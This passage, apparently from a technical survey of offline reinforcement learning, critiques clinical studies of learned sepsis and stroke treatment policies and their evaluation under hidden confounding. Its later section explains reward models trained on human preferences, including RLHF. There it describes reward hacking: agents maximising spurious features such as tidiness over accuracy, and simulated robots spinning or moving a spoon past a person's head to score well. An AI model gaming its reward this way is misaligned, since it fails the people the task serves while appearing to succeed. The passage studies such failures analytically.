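Pessimism penalises actions that are rare in the data, so it can reduce a confounding error by accident when the confounder favours a rare action. It would discourage minimal treatment for the sickest sepsis patients, for example, because doctors rarely tried it. But if confounding makes a common action look better than it is, the penalty falls mainly on the alternatives and makes the error harder to correct.

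Copying the doctors does not guarantee their results either. A policy that matched the recorded treatment frequencies on the ward would treat a random half of patients, and survival would be 0.68. The clinicians achieved 0.696 because they could see who was severely ill.

### Agents that behave well with the wrong reward

Training offline agents on a plainly wrong reward is often not disastrous, which is surprising if they exploit errors in the reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards with their signs reversed, and scored each policy on the true task. The table gives some of their results, on the same 0 to 100 scale as before. ATAC is an algorithm with provable pessimism.

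| Algorithm and data set | Policy in the records | True reward | Zero reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC, hopper-medium | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 91.5 |
| ATAC, hopper-medium-replay | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 48.1 |
| ATAC, halfcheetah-medium-expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 41.0 |
| CQL, walker2d-medium | 62.0 | 81.4 | 2.0 | 14.5 |

The hopper is a one-legged robot that should move forward quickly without falling. In the first row, agents rewarded for doing the opposite of the task did better than agents given the true reward.

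The explanation combines pessimism with the way people collect data. A pessimistic agent avoids actions that lead, immediately or several steps later, to situations missing from the records. In effect, it maximises whatever reward it has, subject to staying in situations the records cover for as long as possible. The paper calls this a survival instinct. Hopper records stop when the robot falls, so an agent that stays in the situations they cover also stays upright. In these data, longer runs also earn more true reward.

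The paper calls such data *positively biased*, meaning that any policy that stays within the data and does well on the given reward also does well on the true task. Its main theorem is that if the data also cover the optimal policy, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm can learn a near-optimal policy from any reward in the class considered. Data from an expert who always acts optimally qualify automatically, because a policy that stays within them copies the expert.

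The protection disappears when the records contain both good and bad ways to keep going. All runs in the halfcheetah data have the same length, and those in the medium-expert set range from very poor to nearly perfect, so staying inside the data doesn't separate good runs from bad ones. There, ATAC with the negated reward scored 41.0, below the policy in the records. Two experimental choices also helped the agents trained on wrong rewards. The researchers chose settings for each data set and each wrong reward by looking at true scores, which nobody could do with only a hospital's records. For the hopper and walker, they also removed the transitions in which the robot fell.

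The study did not include hidden confounding, but its explanation of the survival instinct suggests when that instinct would help. If doctors gave only safe doses, a pessimistic agent with a confounded reward would probably stay within them. The instinct would offer no protection on the ward, because treating and withholding are both common there and patients die after either. The agent would then choose between them based on the confounded reward.

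A good result can also hide a faulty reward. If an agent trained with a learned reward on data like hopper-medium does well, engineers might credit the reward, even though a reward of zero everywhere would have worked just as well. If they then add more varied data to improve the agent, it may start to follow the reward's faults. Li and colleagues recommend training on deliberately wrong rewards as a control. They also warn that the bias in the data can work against the user, in which case even the correct reward would not produce the right behaviour.

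### Scoring a policy without trying it

Off-policy evaluation uses old records to estimate how well a new policy would do. Namkoong and colleagues point out that the usual methods assume that the recorded decisions depended only on recorded features. Hidden confounding breaks this assumption, and *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) notes that the assumption cannot be verified from offline data.

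*Importance weighting* counts past patients more heavily if the new policy would have treated them as the doctors did. If patient $n$ had return $R_n$, the estimate for the new policy $\pi_e$ is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n, \qquad w_n = \prod_t \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where the product runs over that patient's decisions. Given enough records, the estimate is correct if the behaviour policy $\pi_b$ is known, every action that the new policy might take has positive probability in the records, and the recorded state includes all confounders.

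For a policy that withholds treatment from everyone on the ward, treated patients get a weight of 0. Untreated patients get 1/0.5 = 2, because doctors withheld treatment half the time. The estimate is 2 × 425/1,000 = 0.85, the same wrong answer as before. Correct weights would depend on severity, which the database does not record.

Long sequences cause a separate problem. If a policy makes one definite choice at each step, a patient counts toward the estimate only if the doctors made the same choice as the policy every time. If they agreed with the policy on 70% of decisions, only about 1% of patients would have 13 matches in a row. The *effective sample size* indicates how many records contribute to an estimate. Gottesman and colleagues use the number of patients with non-zero weight, which averaged 25 out of 3,855 for their learned policy. Those patients also had unusually short stays.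 Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action kept only 167 patients.

The same study shows how selection can make a bad policy score well. Under one importance-weighting method, never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to beat every other policy, including the doctors' own. Only patients who received neither counted towards its score, and they were at lower risk from the start. The estimates varied too much for a firm ranking, but the error is in the same direction as in the ward example.

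*Direct Q-values* don't use weights. The evaluator averages the learned value function over patients' starting states, using the action that the new policy would choose. This takes little compute, but it scores the policy with the same estimates that the policy was chosen to maximise, so maximisation bias inflates the score. Gottesman and colleagues found similar optimism when they scored policies with a model of patients built from the training data. Survival earned +100 and death −100, discounted over the stay. The doctors' policy was worth about 30, and a policy with no deaths would be worth about 50 at an average length of stay. The model-based estimates went as high as 70.

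*Fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE) removes one source of optimism by fitting a new value function to a fixed policy $\pi$. It repeats the regression

$$Q_{k+1} = \arg\min_f\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{records}}\Big[\big(r + \gamma\, Q_k(s',\pi(s')) - f(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

until the values settle. The next action comes from $\pi$ instead of from a maximum, so the calculation does not go looking for lucky estimates, and its scores can be well below direct Q-values. Using records kept back from training helps for the same reason. FQE still needs adequate coverage, a sufficiently flexible function $f$, and a recorded state that includes all confounders.

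With one decision, the regression learns the average recorded outcome of each action. FQE therefore scores withholding treatment at 0.85 and the clinicians at 0.696, so the new policy appears to save 154 more lives per thousand patients, when it would actually save 46 fewer. Over several crises, FQE would compound the error just as the learner did. "Doubly robust" methods, which combine importance weights with a fitted value function, also arrive at 0.85. They can tolerate an error in one of the two components, but hidden severity makes both misleading.

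Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, trained a steroid policy with CQL on data from 3,070 patients and scored it with FQE. The policy scored 1.94 and the clinicians 1.84, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The policy also used steroids less often, for example in 55% of patients on the first day compared with 63% under the clinicians. That may be an improvement, but FQE could favour using less even when steroids help, if doctors gave them to patients who were sicker than the 17 recorded variables show.

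The study's other checks do not rule out confounding. The policy also scored higher than the clinicians in a second database, but doctors there may choose which patients to treat in the same way. Patients with higher estimated returns survived more often, but the ward's confounded estimates would also pass that test, because they exactly match the survival rates of 0.542 for treated patients and 0.85 for untreated ones.

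Another check is to compare the clinicians' FQE score with the returns they obtained. In the steroid study, survival earned +1 and death −1, and 38.6% of patients died, so the final reward averaged about 0.23. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version with daily bonuses of at most 0.15 for up to seven days. Even the largest possible bonuses would raise the clinicians' average only to about 1.3, so the reported score of 1.84 looks too high unless it is on a different scale. This comparison can reveal a badly fitted value function but not confounding. On the ward, FQE scores the clinicians correctly, since 0.5 × 0.542 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.696, and is wrong only for a policy that changes who gets treated.

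## When the outcome used as reward reflects how ill the patient was

Hospital records contain outcomes such as survival or disability, which depend largely on how ill the patient was before treatment, but seldom show how much the treatment helped. A 2026 study of stroke patients argues that using such an outcome as the reward can create a false improvement, and that a common check for hidden confounding misses it. The results give good reason to distrust small gains but do not establish the proposed cause.

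### Gains that disappeared in a stroke registry

Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, analysed a registry of 129,033 stroke patients at 20 South Korean hospitals. Most of the results concern 44,894 patients who arrived after national guidelines changed in 2018. An agent chose among six treatments, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. The options were combinations of clot-preventing drugs and statins, or none of these drugs. The state contained 421 features, including age, laboratory values and a stroke severity score. The standard final reward was

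$$r = -\frac{m}{6} - 0.3\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{death}] + 0.1\cdot\mathbf{1}[m \le 1],$$

where $m$ is the patient's disability after three months, from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The best outcome therefore scored +0.1 and the worst −1.3.

Rhee tested five families of offline algorithm and 14 reward designs, but not every combination. In an initial comparison with one shared reward, no family improved on the physicians. The later comparisons of rewards all used conservative Q-learning (CQL) at a single setting. Rhee scored each policy with fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) in 15 runs. The table gives each policy's estimated gain (its value minus the physicians' value) with 95% confidence intervals.

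| Reward | Recorded disability | Disability minus prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | +0.0069 (0.0001 to 0.0140) | +0.0033 (−0.0011 to 0.0077) |
| Three months, with deterioration penalty | +0.0101 (0.0058 to 0.0145) | −0.0065 (−0.0111 to −0.0019) |
| Three months, with penalty minus predicted risk | not reported | +0.0025 (−0.0024 to 0.0075) |
| One year | +0.0133 (0.0062 to 0.0205) | −0.0004 (−0.0050 to 0.0040) |

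The penalty subtracted 0.2 if a patient's stroke severity score worsened by at least four points within 72 hours. For the right-hand column, Rhee trained a separate model to predict disability from 743 features and used $-(m-\hat f)/6$ as the final reward, where $\hat f$ is the prediction. This method is called *reward residualisation*. In the third row, Rhee also subtracted each patient's predicted risk of deterioration from the penalty.

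With the standard reward, the gain was barely significant (p = 0.048). The deterioration penalty made it look much more convincing (p = 0.0002), but after both subtractions it was not distinguishable from zero (p = 0.291). All of these gains are small. One point of disability is worth 0.167 on the reward scale, so a gain of 0.0101 is an improvement of 0.06 disability points.

Four of the cells form a 2×2 factorial experiment that varies two parts of the reward. Averaged over the first two rows, subtracting predicted disability lowered the gain by 0.0101 (p = 0.001), and the reduction was 0.0130 larger with the penalty than without it. Rhee describes the second factor as a raw or adjusted penalty, but these figures match a comparison between no penalty and a raw penalty.

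Rhee also reports that subtracting predicted disability accounts for 218.6% of the estimate's fall from +0.0101 to +0.0025. The percentage exceeds 100 because that step lowered the estimate to −0.0065, and subtracting the predicted risk of deterioration then raised it again.

The evaluation method mattered even more than the reward. Across about 450 training runs, estimates from direct Q-values, which score a policy with the value function that selected it, were 5 to 131 times as large as those from FQE. Rhee suggests that published gains of 0.10 to 0.32 based on direct Q-values might shrink to between 0.001 and 0.003 under FQE, but calls this speculative because the ratio depends on the data and the algorithm.

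FQE is not a reliable benchmark here either. With the standard reward, a doubly robust estimate differed from the FQE estimate by 0.055, eight times the estimated gain. Importance weighting was unusable because the effective sample size was only 94 patients.

### Why subtracting the prognosis should change nothing

Rhee attributes the lost gains to *reward-embedded confounding*. The outcome used as the reward reflects baseline severity as well as any effect of treatment, so the apparent benefit of treatment in a policy's estimated value may come from the link between severity and outcome. This can happen even when severity is fully recorded, whereas ordinary hidden confounding involves an unrecorded variable.

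A short calculation casts doubt on this explanation. Suppose $\hat f(x_0)$ predicts disability only from features that were fixed before the first treatment. Leaving aside the death and recovery terms, subtracting the prediction changes a policy's true value to

$$V_{\text{residual}}(\pi) = V_{\text{raw}}(\pi) + \frac{\gamma}{6}\,\mathbb{E}[\hat f(x_0)].$$

No policy can change how ill patients were when they arrived, so the last term is the same for every policy. It cancels when we subtract the physicians' value from the agent's, so it does not affect the true gain. If an estimated gain changes, the cause must be an error in the estimate or some other change in the comparison.

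In the ward with severe and mild patients, subtracting the prognosis model's prediction can change the estimate only if the model includes severity and the state doesn't. If the state includes severity, treatment beats withholding by 0.10 among severe patients and 0.02 among mild ones, with or without the subtraction. If neither the state nor the model includes severity, the model predicts the same survival rate for everyone, 0.696, and withholding still looks better by 0.308.

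The estimate changes only if the prognosis model includes severity and the state does not. The model then predicts survival of 0.49 for severe patients and 0.902 for mild ones. On average, survival is 0.011 above these predictions for treated patients and 0.011 below them for untreated patients. Treatment therefore appears to improve survival by 0.022, which has the right sign but is only about a third of the true benefit of 0.06. The estimate is too small because clinicians treated most of the severe patients, so the prediction for that group already includes much of the treatment's benefit.

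Residualisation can therefore correct for a confounder that the prognosis model includes and the state lacks, but adding the confounder to the state would be simpler.

### What could have lowered the estimate

The residualised three-month reward also drops the separate terms for death and good recovery, which narrows the range of possible rewards from 1.4 to 1.0. If the gain shrank in proportion, it would fall from +0.0069 to +0.0049 even without any confounding. But the gain also disappeared with the one-year rewards, which, as Rhee defines them, never included those terms, so the dropped terms can explain at most part of the result. The one-year comparison uses 35,744 patients from the same registry, so it is not an independent replication.

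The policies also differed, because Rhee trained a separate one for each reward. The effective sample size rose from 0.21% of patients with the standard reward to 2.5% with the residualised one. The patients and physicians were the same, so the second policy must have agreed with the physicians more closely. A policy that changes fewer treatments has less scope to do better or worse than the physicians. Scoring one fixed policy under both rewards would remove this difference, but Rhee does not report doing so.

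The prognosis model may also have used variables that the state lacked. According to an appendix, Rhee removed hospital codes, registration dates, length of stay, and discharge scores for stroke severity and disability when building the 421-feature state. For the prognosis model, the appendix lists only six treatment indicators as removed. The variables removed from the state therefore appear to remain among the prognosis model's 743 features, even though Rhee describes all 743 as baseline features.

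The hospital could be a confounder if hospitals differ in both prescribing and quality of care. Treatment in the acute phase may already have affected the discharge scores, so subtracting a prediction based on them could remove a real benefit of treatment. The invariance argument above would not apply to such a prediction.

The remaining possible explanation is estimation error, and the table contains a direct sign of it. The estimated gains of −0.0065 and +0.0025 come from rewards that differ only by the predicted risk of deterioration, which is supposed to depend only on baseline features. Any fixed policy should therefore have the same true gain under both rewards, yet the estimate changed by 0.0090. Rhee reports p = 0.279 for this change, although the published intervals imply a p-value of at most about 0.06 in a paired comparison. Either noise can be almost as large as the biggest three-month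 gain, or the procedure is systematically affected by a term that should not matter.

The fall from +0.0069 to +0.0033 is also weak evidence by itself. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of their difference is about 0.0039, slightly more than the fall.

Another form of estimation error can occur when a model has severity in its inputs but adjusts for it imperfectly. An analysis without reinforcement learning gives some evidence of this. Rhee used a T-learner, fitting one model of disability to 40,571 patients on statins and another to 4,403 patients not on them, then comparing their predictions. Subtracting predicted disability reduced the estimated benefit of statins by 75%, from 0.0355 to 0.0088. The analysis used no learned policy, FQE or death bonus, so none of these could have caused the reduction. The two models may have adjusted unequally for severity because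 one group was so much larger.

The T-learner results are inconsistent. The unadjusted benefit of 0.0355 equals 0.213 points of disability, but another appendix gives 0.006 points for the same number of patients and covariates.

Rhee addresses the invariance argument only briefly, citing a classic theorem about reward changes that preserve the optimal policy and asserting that its guarantees do not apply when the reward encodes a confounding pathway. But the calculation above doesn't need that theorem, only the condition that treatment cannot change baseline features. An appendix adds the usual causal diagram of confounding, in which baseline severity affects both treatment and outcome. A method that properly compares patients of equal severity would remove the bias.

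On this evidence, reward-embedded confounding is probably not a separate kind of bias. The results are consistent with noise, changes in the policy, and ordinary confounding from variables missing from the state or imperfect adjustment for those it included. Residualisation is still useful as a stress test, as Rhee recommends. If an estimate shifts when a baseline term changes, it is not precise enough to support a gain the size of that shift.

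### The E-value and a conversion that inflates it

Rhee also argues that reward-embedded confounding escapes the E-value, a common measure of how easily hidden confounding could explain a result. The E-value is the smallest risk ratio that an unmeasured confounder would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away an association, after adjustment for the measured variables. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the formula for an observed risk ratio $RR$ above 1:

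$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}.$$

For a risk ratio below 1, we take its inverse first.

On the ward, 45.8% of treated patients died, compared with 15% of untreated ones, a risk ratio of 3.05. The E-value is about 5.6, which is how strongly a confounder would have to be associated with both treatment and death to fully explain that ratio. An E-value doesn't show whether such a confounder exists, but in this case severity exceeds the threshold. Severe patients are nine times as common among the treated as among the untreated, and without treatment they die six times as often as mild patients.

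The stroke study's gains are differences on a continuous scale, so Rhee had to convert them into risk ratios. The chosen conversion was

$$RR = \exp\left(\frac{\text{gain}}{\text{standard error}}\right),$$

which gave an E-value of 18.37 for the gain of +0.0101. The ratio inside the brackets is a test statistic. It grows as an estimate becomes more precise, even if the effect and the confounding stay the same. Rhee's own sensitivity analysis shows the consequence. Treating the 15 runs as three independent units gives an E-value of 18.37, five units give 35.79, and 15 units give 302.43.

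The usual conversion to a risk ratio, which *Stable Marital Histories Predict Happiness and Health Across Educational Groups* applies to survey data, is $RR \approx \exp(0.91\,d)$, where $d$ is the effect in standard deviations of the outcome. Disability in the stroke registry had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, or 0.28 on the reward scale, so the gain of 0.0101 is 0.036 standard deviations and the E-value is about 1.2. The policy trained on the standard reward differed from physicians' choices for about 29% of discharge treatments. Even if the whole gain came from those patients, the E-value would be only about 1.5.

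Rhee acknowledges that the conversion is non-standard and probably gives too high an E-value, and argues that a lower one would only make the gains less robust. That is true, but this concession undermines the claim that the result passed a check for hidden confounding and failed only after residualisation. With an E-value near 1.2, a weak hidden confounder would have been enough to explain the gain.

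### The checklist and the study's limits

Rhee turns these analyses into a six-step checklist for clinical studies of offline learning.

| Step | Check | Result in the stroke study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report FQE, and do not interpret direct Q-values alone if they are at least twice as large | Direct Q-values were 5 to 131 times as large |
| 2 | Use importance weighting only if the effective sample size is at least 10% | 0.21% with the standard reward |
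| 3 | Calculate an E-value | 18.37 at most, by the unusual conversion |
| 4 | Subtract predicted prognosis from the reward | The gain was no longer significant |
| 5 | Compare with causal methods outside reinforcement learning | The T-learner's estimate fell by 75–90% |
| 6 | Check whether patterns hold across subgroups | A severity pattern remained, but a hospital pattern vanished |

Steps 1, 2 and 5 are sensible whatever explains the stroke results. Step 3 needs the standard conversion. Step 4 would be more informative with a fixed policy and a prognosis model that uses only pretreatment variables.

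Rhee applied the checklist to three well-known papers. Two are about sepsis: the AI Clinician paper, discussed below, and *Deep reinforcement learning extracts the optimal sepsis treatment policy from treatment records*, by Choi, Oh and colleagues. The third is about coronary artery disease. None reported FQE or steps 4 to 6. Rhee derived the checklist from a single registry and has not validated it elsewhere.

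The registry is also an unusual test of reinforcement learning. Between the two decisions, 414 of the 421 state features (98.3%) barely changed. Six of the other seven encode the treatment itself, and the last is a severity score that is missing for about 80% of patients. This makes the problem close to a single decision. The hospitals were specialist centres that already followed guidelines closely, which left little room for improvement.

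Over-adjustment could also hide a benefit. Rhee estimates that residualisation absorbs at most 27% of a treatment effect. One check added artificial effects of known size to the outcomes, and the procedure removed 24–26% of the added effect. But this check left the discharge scores unchanged, so it could not detect any loss caused by treatment changing those scores. The final estimate of +0.0025 is compatible with a small real benefit, since its interval extends to 0.0075, or 0.045 points of disability.

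The study shows how easily a team could announce an improvement that its own data do not support. It does not establish a case of reward hacking as defined earlier. That would require evidence that the policy's true return was below the physicians', and nobody has tried the policy on patients.

### The sepsis record

Researchers have debated similar claims about sepsis for much longer. The best known concern the AI Clinician, a 2018 system that chose doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues) reported that the value of the system's treatments was on average reliably higher than that of human clinicians, and that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the system's choices. Jeter and colleagues published a critique, and *Understanding the Artificial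 Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) responded with further details of the method.

The finding about matching doses is weaker evidence than it appears. Gottesman and colleagues, including three members of the AI Clinician team, tested this kind of evidence with a policy they had learned from sepsis records. They plotted mortality against the gap between the recommended and actual doses and found a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at zero, which seemed to show that following the policy saved lives. They also got U-shaped curves for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. For vasopressors, these curves were indistinguishable from the learned policy's.

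Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so when a policy always recommends a dose of zero, mortality rises with the gap between the recommended dose and the dose given. The other policies produced similar curves because most of the doses they could recommend were tiny compared with the largest ones given. In the ward, too, patients whose care matched a policy of never treating survived 85% of the time and the others 54%, although that policy is the worst one available.

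Gottesman and colleagues also found that small technical choices changed the recommendations. They grouped patients' measurements into 100 clusters and learned a policy from the clusters, then repeated this from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original fell to 14%. Two policies that disagree this often can't both be optimal in most situations unless many treatments are equally good.

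*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) advises readers to ask whether the algorithm had access to everything that influenced the clinicians' decisions, how many patients effectively contribute to the evaluation, and whether the policy would behave as intended in practice.

*Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a larger re-examination, found that the evaluation methods could not reliably identify bad policies. The study ran 17,550 evaluations on a public sepsis data set, combining ten policies, nine metrics, three rewards and 13 patient groups with repeated training runs. The policies included simple baselines such as random treatment and giving everyone the maximum dose.

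With a reward based on a hospital warning score, the clinicians' actual return was −4.39, where higher is better. Weighted importance sampling, which rescales the importance weights to sum to one, estimated a return of −3.84 for random treatment, better than both the clinicians and CQL (−4.10). The doubly robust method estimated that every policy would outperform the clinicians, even giving everyone the maximum dose, which had an estimated return of −0.19. The ranking of algorithms also depended on the reward. Deep Q-learning ranked first most often with the warning score and CQL with survival, while plain imitation of doctors beat all the reinforcement learning methods with an organ-failure score.

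Luo and colleagues interpret the baselines' wins as a fault in the evaluation, since nobody expects random doses to outperform doctors. Their experiments do not distinguish hidden confounding from other possible causes, such as small samples and poor models of the doctors' behaviour. But if an evaluation method can rank random treatment above the doctors, a high score for a learned policy is weak evidence that the policy is better than the doctors.

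In a more careful study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned a rule for when to add vasopressin for patients already receiving norepinephrine, the standard first vasopressor. They trained the rule on 3,608 patients in California and tested it on another 10,217 from 227 hospitals. The rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of the test patients, whereas clinicians gave it to 31%. The adjusted odds of death in hospital were lower when care matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

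Kalimouttou and colleagues report an E-value of 1.46. Death was common in these data, so the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio. Inverting the odds ratio of 0.81 and taking the square root gives 1.11, which the standard formula converts to the reported E-value. The same calculation for the confidence limit nearest to no effect gives 1.27. A fairly weak confounder could therefore explain the result. The Californian data did not include the source of infection or when doctors brought it under control, and either could affect both treatment and survival.

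The direction of any such bias is uncertain. Clinicians tend to reserve vasopressin for sicker patients, which would make the drug look harmful. A confounder that explained the apparent benefit would have to make the drug look better than it is. For example, the study mentions that units that start vasopressin early may also watch their patients more closely.

The study's other checks gave mixed results. To test for bias, Kalimouttou and colleagues used an outcome that the rule should not affect: whether death fell in an odd or even time block. They found no significant association, but the odds ratio was 1.17 with an interval from 0.94 to 1.44, so the test could have missed a bias almost as large as the main effect. The association with mortality was not significant when they used two-hour instead of one-hour steps, or when they gave each part of the reward equal weight.

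Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, criticise the reward, which subtracted 20 points for death and added one for each reduction in the norepinephrine dose. Repeated small rewards could therefore add up to more than the penalty for death. They also consider the mortality benefit larger than expected, because randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs give a risk ratio for death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04). An odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds here to a risk ratio of about 0.90, which lies inside that interval, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. The trials also did not test this rule for when to start the drug.

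Kalimouttou and colleagues worked only from existing records, and they call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside. The review *Transforming sepsis management* wrongly describes their work as a prospective validation in real intensive care units.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an average gain can hide poor advice for complex cases. The researchers evaluated an AI system's recommendations on the records of 6,928 sepsis patients. The recommendations improved on the doctors' decisions overall but performed significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then asked 228 critical care physicians to make six complex decisions. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always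 followed the advice.

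## Reward models learned from preferences and user feedback

The hospital studies started from a recorded outcome. Developers of a chatbot, or of a robot that feeds people who cannot feed themselves, have no such outcome to use, so they collect people's judgements, such as choices between two answers or clicks during ordinary use, and train a reward model to predict them. They then train an agent on the model's predictions. If the model rewards a feature that merely accompanied good behaviour, the agent can earn reward by producing the feature without the behaviour.

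### From choices to a reward function

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each option a score $r$ and sets the probability that a person prefers $B$ to $A$ at

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(B) - r(A)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. For a robot, the score of a whole run is the sum of the rewards for its steps. Training adjusts a network $r_\theta$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

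$$-\sum \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(\text{preferred}) - r_\theta(\text{rejected})\big).$$

In the second stage, an agent learns a policy that scores highly under $r_\theta$. Chatbot developers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They usually maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_\theta] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the KL divergence measures how far the new policy's outputs depart from those of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the price of departing.

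Preference data records which answer a person chose, but not why. Suppose careful writers produce answers that are both accurate and tidy. People who care only about accuracy will mostly choose the tidy answer, so a reward model can predict their choices from tidiness. The writer's care is the confounder that makes tidiness a spurious signal of what people prefer.

### A two-feature example

Let the true reward $x$ be an answer's accuracy, with variance 1. The network measures accuracy imperfectly, as $w = x + \text{noise}$, where the noise has variance 0.5. It also measures tidiness, $z$, which has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with $x$. Changing an answer's tidiness does nothing to its accuracy. With unlimited data, regression of the true reward on the two measurements gives

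$$\hat r = 0.275\,w + 0.652\,z.$$

This model explains 86% of the variance in true reward. If the features are normally distributed, fitting the model to choices instead of rewards would shrink both weights by the same factor, so the weight on tidiness would still be more than twice the weight on measured accuracy.

As a prediction, this is the best linear one available. Without $z$, the model would explain only 67% of the variance. For noise variance $v$ and correlation $\rho$, the weights are

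$$\frac{1-\rho^2}{1+v-\rho^2} \ \text{ on } w \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\rho v}{1+v-\rho^2} \ \text{ on } z.$$

If the network measured accuracy perfectly, tidiness would get no weight. With a correlation of 0.9, tidiness gets more weight than accuracy once the noise variance exceeds 0.21.

Suppose an agent has a fixed amount of effort, and raising accuracy or tidiness by one unit takes the same amount. A unit of accuracy adds 0.275 to its score and a unit of tidiness adds 0.652, so the agent puts all its effort into tidiness, and the true reward does not change. This effort is wasted, but it is reward hacking only if the old policy was already putting effort into accuracy and the agent moved that effort to tidiness. The loss is smaller if the effort needed for each change grows with the square of its size. The agent then splits its effort and achieves 39% of the largest possible gain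 in accuracy.

The same reward model does far less damage if the agent only selects among the old policy's answers, because the tidy ones among them still tend to be accurate. Drawing four answers and keeping the one with the highest predicted reward raises accuracy by 0.96 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.03 for a perfect reward model. An exact KL penalty works similarly in this example, because tidy but inaccurate answers are rare under the old policy, so the penalty for producing them is large. The gain in accuracy is 86% of what a perfect reward would give at the same $\beta$.

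This reassuring result holds only if tidiness and accuracy are correlated among answers to the same question. If they are correlated only because easy questions tend to get answers that are both tidy and accurate, tidiness doesn't help identify the best of four answers to one question.

### High test accuracy, poor policies

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, made the first systematic study of this failure, using simulated robots. For each task, they trained an expert policy on the true reward, then added random actions at six levels, from none to all, to get runs of varying quality. A program chose between the runs in every pair by comparing their true returns, and 324 runs gave 52,326 pairs. They fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to these choices and trained a new agent on it. The table shows averages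 over three training runs.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward | Learned reward of the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with an arm | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 and 124.0 |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

The last column shows that the learned reward was higher for the poor policy than for the good one in every task, so the training algorithm was successfully optimizing the learned reward.

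The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. High speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training runs, so the robot got a large score by spinning very fast. In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all runs. The reward model had learned to reward a lower signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth, rather than a shorter distance, so it gave the highest rewards for moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

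At least two of the three results probably meet the earlier definition of reward hacking, if success is a fair measure of true return. If the runs were split equally among the six noise levels, the expert's runs alone would give the records a success rate of about 14% for reaching and 16% for scratching. The learned policies succeeded in 10% of attempts at reaching and 1% at scratching.

Training on more comparisons helped some tasks more than others. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate on the feeding task from 6% to 60%. On the reaching task, the success rate rose only from 4% to 10%, while the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. Results were better for a simulated running robot, whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. With the two larger data sets, its learned reward no longer favoured the worse policy.

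Tien and colleagues then varied one factor at a time. In the reaching task, the true reward depends on the distance to the target and the force applied, but the reward model also received joint angles and speeds. Removing these distractor features greatly improved the policy. It did not help in the feeding task, where the misleading feature, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, is one that the true reward depends on. Removing every irrelevant input therefore does not guarantee that the model will use the relevant ones correctly.

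The experiment closest to hidden confounding removed all information about the food from the feeding robot's inputs. The reward model learned to reward bringing the spoon close to the mouth, and the robot did so while spilling the food. Success fell from 97% to 4%. An agent with the same restricted inputs but the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, so the robot could do the task without the missing information, but the reward model needed it to learn what people wanted.

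When a simulated user got about 3% of comparisons wrong, the reward model scored at least as well on new comparisons as one trained on error-free choices, but the policies trained on it were far worse. In a separate test, a larger network learned a reward that was closer to the true reward on the training runs (a distance of 0.210, compared with 0.233 for the smaller network) but further from it on the states that trained agents visited (0.707, compared with 0.598).

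Two remedies failed. The first was to penalise behaviour unlike the training runs, using a penalty estimated by a classifier. Performance got worse, which Tien and colleagues attribute to the agent exploiting the penalty as well. The KL penalty in the two-feature example worked because it was exact, and this result suggests that estimated penalties may not be reliable. The second remedy was to collect ten runs from the current policy in each of 50 rounds and add comparisons involving them to the training data. In this preliminary test, test error stayed low but the policies remained poor.

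These agents all practised freely in a simulator, and only their reward came from fixed records. A pessimistic offline agent might have avoided the fast spinning, because the records didn't include it. Apart from the food experiment, the study is therefore better evidence about poor coverage than about hidden confounding.

### Ripples in a glass of water

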